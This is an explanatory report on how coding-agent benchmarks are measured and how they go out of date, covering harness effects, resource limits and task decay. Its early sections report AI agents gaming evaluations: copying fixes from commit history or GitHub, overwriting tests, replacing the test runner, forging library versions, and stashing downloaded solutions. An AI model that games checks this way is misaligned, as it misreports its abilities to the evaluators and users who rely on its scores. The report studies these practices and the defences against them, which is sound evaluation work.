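Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026. The Decoder reports that it did so because agents had copied answers from the commit history. The index had used a version called SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

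When DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro in the index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. That low score fits Datacurve's finding that GPT models didn't search the commit history for fixes. But DeepSWE also has different tasks and a different verifier, so the new ranking doesn't show how much copying affected the old one.

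### Changing the tests or the environment

An agent that can alter its tests can pass them without solving the task. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI made from paid freelance programming jobs, had this flaw. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing a single job. This doesn't mean that the models on the benchmark's leaderboard had exploited the flaw.

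Restoring the original tests before grading prevents an agent from passing by changing them, but the result still depends on the other software in the environment. SWE-bench Pro's original verifier restored the tests and then ran them in the container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could pass by replacing the program that runs the tests, without editing any of the project's code.

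Some agents also altered the environment on their own. With the network closed, they couldn't download a library they needed, so they made a fake version outside the patch. Gemini did this or something similar in three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a library version. Their patches passed in the agents' own containers but failed in clean ones. A patch that runs only with a stand-in library isn't finished, though a programmer might reasonably use a stand-in to keep working when the real library is missing.

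### Misconduct or ordinary engineering?

Programmers often read a project's history to learn why a line of code exists or when a bug first appeared. If they find that a newer version already fixes the bug, using that fix is usually sensible. An agent that does the same in a benchmark hasn't broken a rule unless the task prohibited it. But its score is misleading as evidence that it can solve new issues, which have no later fix to copy.

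Evaluators define cheating differently. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) accepts routine history browsing, even if it reveals later commits, but counts deliberate searches for the fix as cheating. It found that nearly every model tested made such searches in an environment that contained no answers. Artificial Analysis instead judges by what the agent obtained, so on Terminal-Bench an agent that searches for a solution, finds nothing and then works out the answer keeps its pass.

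Artificial Analysis's rule makes sense for a score meant to show coding ability, because a failed search for the answer doesn't solve the task. Failed searches are more relevant to a company deciding what an agent should be allowed to access, because an agent that looks through other folders for an answer could come across passwords or private files on a developer's computer.

Jain adds that some benchmarks are meant to test how well agents use the information around a codebase, so open access may be part of the task. For example, if the task were to bring a fix from a new release into an old one, finding the fix would be part of the job.

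### Epoch AI's controls and the alternatives

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified in a minimal Linux container with no network access. Before the agent starts, the evaluators remove all project history after the date of the original issue. The agent can run commands, edit files and read the earlier history, much as a developer could have when the issue was new. The evaluators instruct the agent in the prompt not to modify the tests, because the project's official tests will grade the patch, and a sensible redesign might fail them if it changes the expected behavior.

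These controls rule out some tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16, including some whose tests need the network. This probably has little effect on scores. GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without those tasks.

Cursor and CAIS remove all but one commit from the history. This makes it easier to be sure that no later commit remains, but it also removes older commits that might explain the code. The software company Superconductor keeps the earlier history, as Epoch AI does. After removing the later commits and blocking GitHub, it reran its benchmark and found no sign in the agents' logs that they had used later commits. Only two agents had tried to fetch more history.

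Trimming a repository's history is of limited use if agents can still reach the web. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company removed later commits from SWE-bench Pro, agents could still find the project and its solution on GitHub. CAIS blocks GitHub's addresses but warns that stronger models may find other ways around its controls. Dan and colleagues instead block everything except the connection to the model. They also turn off web tools that run outside the container, which blocking the container's network doesn't affect. Before they closed the network, Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

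To prevent tampering, evaluators can keep grading separate from the agent. Dan and colleagues take only the agent's patch and run the tests on it in a new container. DeepSWE has run its verifier separately since version 1.1. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the verifier rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. Separate grading won't catch a fake library that the agent includes in the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches.

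Artificial Analysis leaves the internet open for FrontierCode and checks the transcripts, the records of what each agent did. A program searches them for signs that the agent opened the original pull request or fetched the solution. Clear cases score zero, and a model reviews passing runs where the evidence is weaker. Internet access lets agents install software and read documentation, but a passing run still counts if the checks miss a lookup. Publishing transcripts lets other people look for missed cases. The US standards agency NIST notes that the public logs of SWE-bench submissions let outsiders assess the effect of the history loophole after its discovery.

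Blocking network access excludes a lot of ordinary programming work from the test, such as looking up error messages, reading the documentation for a new version of a library, and installing packages that turn out to be needed. The agent has to rely on the supplied files and its model's training. This may favor models that learned more about the relevant libraries over models that are good at finding and using information.

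As a compromise, Cursor allows downloads from approved package registries but blocks the rest of the internet. If the task is to repair a published library, however, a later release on the registry may contain the fix. Evaluators could avoid this by giving agents an archive of packages and documentation frozen at the date of the issue. Agents could then look up what a developer could have looked up at the time, although someone would have to assemble an archive for every task.

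## Does the score belong to the model, the harness or the whole product?

Removing a repository's history or its network connection changes what an agent can do without changing its model, and switching to a different harness can do the same. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four scores on SWE-bench Pro. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 45.9% in a standardized harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. CAIS measured 51.4% with a bare command line, and Anthropic reported 51.6%. The highest score is 9.5 points above the lowest, about twice the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models in SEAL.

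### What each part of a harness can change

At each step of a run, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, executes the command the model returns and adds the output to the conversation. The model retains nothing between steps, so it works only from what the harness sends. A fault in any part of this process can therefore look like a lack of ability in the model.

The prompt usually contains more than the task. Terminal-Bench 3.0 tells agents how much time they have, and Epoch AI reminds the model after every turn how many tokens it has left. An agent with this information can submit a simple solution before the limit instead of losing a half-finished one. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which LangChain, a maker of agent software, raised one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt and adding self-checks and other software around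 the model.

An agent's score can rise when tools are removed or added. When the web-hosting company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Adding a search tool called WarpGrep raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about two points.

The harness also has to shorten long conversations, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 office and programming tasks and found that one of them, Nanobot, shortened too early. In 38 of 237 inspected runs, Nanobot replaced a tool's output with a notice before the output had reached the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one run, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its fix until its 46th request.

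Errors do less damage when the harness returns a useful message and the agent can try again. In the general tasks that Yao and colleagues sampled, agents recovered from about 90% of tool errors.

The harness affects how runs fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses and classified the failures. Goose mostly gave up when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was similar for both models, but part of it came from the setup, because only OpenCode had no turn limit.

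### Three things a score can describe

A score may describe a model in a common harness, where every model gets the same prompt, tools and limits. Comparing these scores shows which model does better under those conditions. This helps a developer choose a model for their own agent if that agent resembles the common harness.

A score may also describe what a model can do in the best harness anyone has found for it. Safety evaluators need this kind of score because a poor harness could make a model look less capable of autonomous work than it is. The score is still a lower limit on the model's ability, since a better harness may exist.

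The score may also apply to a product as sold, such as Claude Code or Codex with its usual settings. This is the right score for a team deciding which product to buy. If the seller changes the harness, the score can change even though the model's name stays the same.

Teams may also build larger systems around these products. Gorinova and colleagues distinguish an agent harness, which runs a model on one task, from a system harness, which coordinates many such runs. In their system harness, NS2, one agent splits a feature request into smaller issues, others write the code, and others review and test it. Coding benchmarks usually give one agent one already defined task, so their scores don't measure how well such a system divides the work and catches mistakes.

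### Why leaderboards exaggerate the effect of the harness

Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The highest, from ForgeCode, scored 79.8%. The maintainers' own harness, Terminus 2, scored 62.9%, and Claude Code came last with 58.0%. Since all nine entries use the same model, Gorinova and colleagues conclude that its ability can't explain the spread of almost 22 points.

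That is correct, but the harness design can't explain all of it either. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes. Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that in several trials the agent had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in this file, and they rescored those trials to zero. Their notice doesn't include the model or the corrected score, so it is unclear how much of the 79.8% came from copying. Without ForgeCode, the highest of the remaining eight scores is 75.3%.

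The lowest score is also doubtful. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points when the maintainers repaired faulty tasks for version 2.1. Other entries would probably have gained too, but this was the largest gain among the pairs the maintainers compared.

Entries on an open leaderboard can also differ in ways that have little to do with harness design. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 ran with altered time limits on the first version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that OB-1 returned to first place after a rerun with the correct limits. The maintainers later removed it for storing encrypted solutions in its program. They also removed an agent called Pilot, whose developers had uploaded the tests with it.

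Even honest developers can tune a harness to a benchmark's public tasks. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model carries this risk. The gap between the best and worst entries tends to grow as more people submit, because a new entry can widen the range but not narrow it.

For the version 2.1 leaderboard, the maintainers ran every entry themselves. Terminal-Bench lists six models both in their vendor's own harness and in Terminus 2:

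| Model | Vendor's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Five of the six models did better in their vendor's harness, usually by a few points. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in Google's harness, so a vendor's product isn't necessarily the best harness for its model.

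### What controlled comparisons found

Vats and Golev used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of the same type. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of them in Goose and 50% in each of the other two harnesses. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than these pass rates imply, and by those counts the largest gap would be 10 points. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between harnesses.

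The difference in reported token use was much larger. OpenCode reported about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took a similar number of turns, but this probably overstates the real difference. Goose's total for Qwen works out at only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally resends its instructions and the conversation every turn. Vats and Golev took the totals from the harnesses' own reports and acknowledge that different counting methods may explain part of the gap. Yao and colleagues counted the tokens in all requests to the models, including cached input, and found that OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many per task as Goose. They used different tasks, models and software versions, but those differences seem unlikely to explain why the two ratios are so far apart.

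Arjmandi asked whether models solve more tasks in their own vendor's harness. He ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, then ran both models in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from many companies. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 80 tasks twice, with a separate virtual machine for every run.

The 80 tasks came from his private set of 256. He included all 24 tasks on which the two vendor systems had disagreed in a first pass, then added 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. This selection gives the comparison more tasks on which results are likely to differ, but the solve rates on these 80 tasks don't represent those on the full set.

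Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in the neutral harness. The 95% interval for the vendor harness's advantage runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. Both intervals include the leads of 4 to 5 points that the same two models had in their vendors' harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so these results don't show that the harnesses are equally good.

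The average for Opus also conceals two opposite results. On 61 tasks from company codebases, it solved 37.7% in Anthropic's harness and 46.7% in the neutral one. On 19 contest problems, it solved 84.2% and 60.5%. Weighting the two differences by the number of tasks gives the overall result:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25 points

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm the pattern. If it holds, a benchmark with more contest problems would have favored Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. Its results on company code were almost equal in the two harnesses, and it had a perfect score on the contest problems in both.

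The neutral harness was slower. With Opus, its median completed run took 596 seconds, compared with 392 in Anthropic's harness, and the agent made about twice as many tool calls. At list prices, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the study reported much larger ratios because the software that recorded token use counted cached text twice for the neutral harness. The corrected costs matched OpenAI's charges to within 4%. On the Anthropic account, 58 runs left no usage record, so the true cost ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness caused the missing charges.

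Zhang and colleagues found larger effects on pass rates. They built three harnesses and ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The second harness added retries and conversation shortening to the minimal one. The full harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models. Within any one harness, the three models were at most 5 points apart.

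Zhang and colleagues calculate from these scores that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on what they chose to compare. They selected three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and built one harness without features that agents normally have. Including a weaker model or improving the minimal harness would have lowered the ratio. They don't claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

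| Comparison | Models | Harnesses | Spread for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorinova and colleagues, from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 9 leaderboard entries | 21.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6 | Vendor's own and Terminus 2 | 0.4 to 8.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3, from minimal to full | 8.5 to 13.0 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 open-source products | 2 to 8 points |
| Arjmandi | 2 | Vendor's own and neutral | 1.25 points |
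| Yao and colleagues, general tasks | 10 | 7 products | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for one |

The last row uses an average score with partial credit instead of a pass rate. The controlled results suggest that switching between two well-developed harnesses usually changes a score by less than ten points. A bare or badly matched harness can lower the score by much more.

### When the harness reverses a ranking

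An interaction occurs when the effect of the harness depends on the model, which can change the ranking. Yao and colleagues report a large one between two models that can run on a company's own hardware:

| Model | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | 52.7 |

Qwen leads Gemma by 5.8 points in OpenCode but trails it by 26.8 in Goose. Switching from OpenCode to Goose lowers Gemma's score by 6.6 points and Qwen's by 39.2, from 65.1 to 25.9. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would show a clear winner, but which model won would depend on the harness.

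Qwen often tried to open files in Goose with a tool called "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has such a tool, but Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line. Other models switched to the command line. Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, on 33 of the 261 tasks that the researchers inspected. Even if all 33 tasks would otherwise have earned full marks, these calls would explain only about 13 of the 39 points that Qwen lost. In other runs, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan or the required files.

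Reversals between models with similar scores need more caution. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of one pair of models across one pair of harnesses. But if the three models were equally good and chance determined which model in each pair scored higher, the expected number would still be 4.5. In one harness, Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a point, a difference of one successful run out of 200.

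The ranking of two leading models on SWE-bench Pro also depends on whose results are used. In CAIS's command-line harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, about 6 points more than GPT-5.4. In the developers' own figures, Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, about 4 points less than GPT-5.4. The harness may not explain the whole reversal, because when CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, it still scored 2 points below Opus 4.6's command-line result. The developers' runs may also have differed from CAIS's in other settings.

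### Reasoning effort, tokens and time

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much computation they use before they answer. Gorinova and colleagues point out that changing this setting can change the result even if the model and the harness stay the same. Epoch AI notes that some agent products fix or adjust it themselves. Arjmandi, for example, lists medium effort for GPT-5.5 in Codex but no setting for the same model in the neutral harness, so it is unclear whether the two runs used the same effort.

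Systems with nearly equal pass rates can use very different amounts of computation. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8%. Terminal-Bench reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many tokens and cost about 40% less. Their scores might have differed more under a tight budget.

Output length limits can also affect a model's score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. Terminal-Bench's maintainers note that they didn't turn on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. Sonnet 5's score therefore partly reflects that choice.

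Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Epoch reran key models and now shows only results from the new setup by default. Combining old and new results in one chart would have overstated how much the newer models had improved.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count unfinished work when an agent runs out of time. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded the code as it stood. Of the 81 graded runs that he stopped, 22 had already produced a correct patch. With Opus 4.8, the neutral harness reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those passed. Anthropic's harness reached it once, and that run failed.

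The study's planning documents had said that a timeout would count as a failure. Under that rule, Opus's score in the neutral harness would have fallen from 50.0% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by almost six points instead of trailing by one. Grading the unfinished code is reasonable for measuring whether the agent had found a fix, but a user who has to wait for the agent to finish may care more about the stricter score.

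Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids most of this problem by giving every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. But with a limit this long, the score no longer distinguishes agents that finish in ten minutes from those that need five hours, so the time taken has to appear beside it.

### Memory and machines

An agent installs software and runs programs, so its success can depend on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system let containers exceed it for short periods.

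Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. When the recommended resources were a strict maximum, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times those resources, the share fell to 2.1%. The model's score didn't rise by more than chance could explain, because many of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

Going from three times the recommended amount to no limits cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory, so the tasks became easier. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than at the strictest setting.

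One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing large data-science libraries and, under a strict memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others program the mathematics directly and succeed. Both approaches can work with more memory, so the limit can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when many people were using it, but didn't measure this effect. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with skepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The uncertainty from differences in setup is in addition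 to the sampling error.

The AI company AI21 studied more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. According to Gorinova and colleagues, it found that run scheduling, container resources and random seeds all materially affected the pass rate, even with the same model and harness.

Benchmarks that measure speed depend even more on the machine. The agent must make a program faster, and the verifier compares running times. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the reference solutions of 740 such tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same number of virtual processors and the same amount of memory but different chips. The researchers ran each solution 12 times, three times on each type.

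| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The benchmark's own rule is the one its makers used to select tasks. GSO, for example, generally requires a reference solution to make every selected test at least 1.2 times as fast. Even a solution with an independent 95% chance of meeting such a rule in each replay would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time, so tasks not counted in the last column aren't necessarily useless.

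SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, because its typical reference solution changed the measured running time by only 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same solution typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the change is so small because SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the developers made faster. The reference solutions in GSO and SWE-fficiency typically cut the running time by more than half, so small variations seldom hide the improvement.

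SWE-fficiency's scoring formula gives poor results so much weight that an agent's ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the total. One unlucky slow run among those tasks could noticeably change the overall score.

### Common harness or native harness?

Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* advises people who want to evaluate a model rather than an agent to consider its neutral harness, Terminus. With a common harness, a company can't raise its model's score by building better software around it. Other researchers can also run old and new models the same way and repeat the test without access to a commercial product.

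But a common harness can suit some models better than others. CAIS ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, a common harness, and in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models. Moving to Codex added only about 4 points to the full model's score, but raised mini from 38.3% to 50.7% and nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. The full model's lead over nano was about 13 points in Terminus 2 but less than 3 in Codex. Someone who saw only the Terminus 2 results would conclude that nano was much worse at programming, although most of the gap disappears in Codex.

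A possible reason is that developers train models with particular tools. Epoch AI tries to account for this by including one editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's. Other companies often adopt these tools, but a model trained with a different tool could still be at a disadvantage.

A native harness is closer to what customers use, but it gives companies more opportunity to tune their software to the benchmark. It also makes comparisons uneven, because not every model is tested in a harness from its own developer. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

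Yao and colleagues estimated how much is lost by using one harness for every model. They picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. For their ten models, a well-chosen shared harness was nearly as good on average, though its scores could be badly wrong for a particular pairing, such as Qwen and Goose.

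The choice of harness may matter less for the strongest models. In the same study, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 87.3% in Terminus 2, and Snorkel AI lists 87.4% for the same model in Codex, but scores this high leave little room for a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, but the share of tasks it fully completed varied by 9 percentage points between harnesses. Each combination ran only once, so some of that variation is due to chance.

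Running each model in both a common and a native harness would show how much the choice of harness matters, though it takes at least twice as many runs. Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and limits. If the same model wins in both harnesses by more than chance could explain, evaluators have good reason to credit the model. If the ranking changes, they should publish both results instead of naming an overall winner.

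### What a report has to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the harness in seven parts, from its tools and its handling of context to its permissions. Gorinova and colleagues ask leaderboards to require the model, the harness version, an identifier for the exact environment and the version of the benchmark, along with at least one run in which something other than the model changes. Together with the measurements of time and memory limits, these proposals suggest the following minimum for any published score:

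- the exact model version and its reasoning effort;
- the harness and its version, with the prompt, the tools and any changes from the default settings;
- how the harness shortens long conversations and handles errors;
- the limits on turns, tokens and time, and how the evaluators graded unfinished runs;
- the guaranteed processing power and memory, the point at which the system shuts a container down, and the agent's internet access;
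- the type of processor, if the benchmark measures speed;
- the benchmark version, any tasks left out, the number of attempts and the treatment of infrastructure errors;
- the tokens, cost and time per task, and how the evaluators counted them.

Most of this information fits on one page. CAIS, for example, reports that it gave every SWE-bench Pro task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, and explains how it blocked access to the solutions. The seller of a commercial product may keep its prompt secret, but can still give the version number and settings and label the result as a score for the product.

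Even with disclosure, a company can try ten harnesses and publish only the best result, which may then appear beside another company's only attempt. Companies should therefore also report how many harnesses they tried and whether they tuned them on the benchmark's tasks.

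## How a benchmark goes out of date

A benchmark score can lose its meaning over time, even when it is reported with every detail of its harness. The tasks stay fixed while models, the software the tasks depend on, and programmers' work change. Four processes put a benchmark out of date, and they affect scores in different ways.

| Process | Effect on scores | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
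| Saturation | Improvements barely register | Leading models differ by a few tasks, and hard tasks have pass rates as high as easy ones |
| Accumulating exposure | Raises the scores of newer models | Newer models gain more on old tasks than on fresh ones |
| Environment decay | Often lowers scores but can raise them | The reference solution stops passing, or an unchanged model scores differently on a rerun |
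| Drift in the work | None | Nothing in the benchmark's own results, but scores predict performance on current work less well |

Rerunning an old model helps distinguish changes in models from changes in how they are tested. The model can't have learned anything since its training ended, so if its score changes by more than chance would explain, the tasks, the environment or the method must have changed. This works best with open-weight models, whose files anyone can keep, because a company can alter a hosted model without renaming it.

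### Verified and Pro, from adoption to retirement

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and its scores soon became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026, progress seemed to have stalled, as the best score had risen only six points in six months. OpenAI audited the hardest tasks and found signs of memorized solutions, and on February 23, 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. It argued that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and advised other companies to report SWE-bench Pro instead.

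Scores on Verified rose again after the stall. Vals AI, a testing company, runs most models in the same minimal harness. In that harness, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0%. The top seven models were then within two percentage points of one another, or ten tasks. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer tests new models on it.

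OpenAI had described the roughly 82 faulty tasks in its audit as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 67 of the faulty ones. As on Pro, it may have passed some of them by guessing or from memory. Subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100% would therefore have underestimated the highest achievable score.

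The results by difficulty also show the saturation. Vals AI groups the tasks by the time a developer would need:

| Model | Under 15 minutes | 15 to 60 minutes | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97% | 95% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42 of the tasks that take one to four hours but missed some of the shortest ones. Perhaps all of these tasks are now easy for the best models, and the remaining failures come from faulty tests and chance. The pass rates also fit the model remembering the fixes, because knowing the fix saves the most work on the longest tasks.

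When agents already solve nearly every task in a benchmark, large improvements barely change their scores. An agent that halves its failures gains 25 percentage points if it started at 50%, but only 1.5 if it started at 97%.

SWE-bench Pro also went out of date, but faster. When Scale AI launched it in September 2025, GPT-5 led with 23.3%, and OpenAI reports that the best score reached 80.3% within eight months. Newer models account for only part of this rise. In October 2025, Scale AI published new results "without cap limit", and Deng and colleagues later listed GPT-5 at 41.8%. If GPT-5 had the same settings in both results, 18.5 of the 57 points came from a change in how the evaluators ran the model.

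Published results also lagged behind the models. In an abstract presented at a conference in July 2026, Deng and colleagues still reported that the best models solved fewer than 45% of the public tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro that month, five months after making it. The repaired benchmark is still not useful for ranking the strongest models, because Opus 5 fails only four of its 642 tasks.

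In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues found no Verified scores in the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only the Opus 5.5 report included Pro scores. Researchers still use both benchmarks to study grading errors. *TestJack* specifies an exact revision of each because maintainers keep repairing the tasks, and the number of wrong passes depends on the revision.

### Tasks that depend on the outside world

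A container preserves the files inside it, but a task may also depend on websites, package servers or the date. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, the verifier often checks for a particular element in a web page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the benchmark's release.

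The 13 broken tasks reportedly lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in their section of the benchmark. These tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have completed all of them correctly. The figure is best treated as an upper limit on the loss.

Tasks decay faster the more they use the live web. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and attributed seven to broken tasks. Five of the seven came from AssistantBench, where agents look things up on the open web and ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. None of the 24 failed runs from WorkArena, which uses business software, involved a broken task.

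Coding tasks depend less on live websites, but they can also go out of date. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro required the year to be 2025, so the same solution could pass in December 2025 and fail in January 2026. Scale AI removed those tests in February 2026.

Evaluators can repair many such faults. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 489 of Verified's 500 tasks, then fixed the remaining environments and used the full set for later models. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark comes out. Freezing keeps results reproducible, but it means agents are never tested with the current versions of their tools.

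### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Careful checking before release doesn't keep a benchmark from going out of date. The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through manual review, audits by language models and attempts to cheat the tests. Within months, there were more than 50 open reports from users of faulty tasks.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then audited all 89 tasks. One AI agent collected evidence from a task's files, earlier runs and user reports. A second classified any defect and proposed a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the proposal. Maintainers decided which repairs to accept and released the result as version 2.1.

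The audit found defects in 28 tasks (31%), some of which had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve tasks broke after release because packages, websites or other outside resources changed. Eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time.

Version 2.1 came out about six months after 2.0, so roughly one task in seven had drifted in half a year. At a constant rate, about a quarter would drift within a year, though the most fragile tasks probably break first. The AI auditors did not reliably recognize drift, but rerunning the reference solutions exposed it.

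Drift affected scores less than its frequency suggests. Eight of the 12 drifted tasks had no other defect. After the repairs, the average pass rate fell on six of these eight, rose on one and stayed the same on one, and most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. In six of the eight, the repair was to the reference solution, a fixed script that fails if a package disappears from its usual address. An agent can look for the package elsewhere.

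In one of the eight, overfull-hbox, decay had made the task too easy. A broken build had left the verifier without the correct data to compare against, so it accepted outputs that it should have rejected. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. The effect of decay depends on which part breaks and how. In OSWorld, for example, changes to websites made the verifier reject good work.

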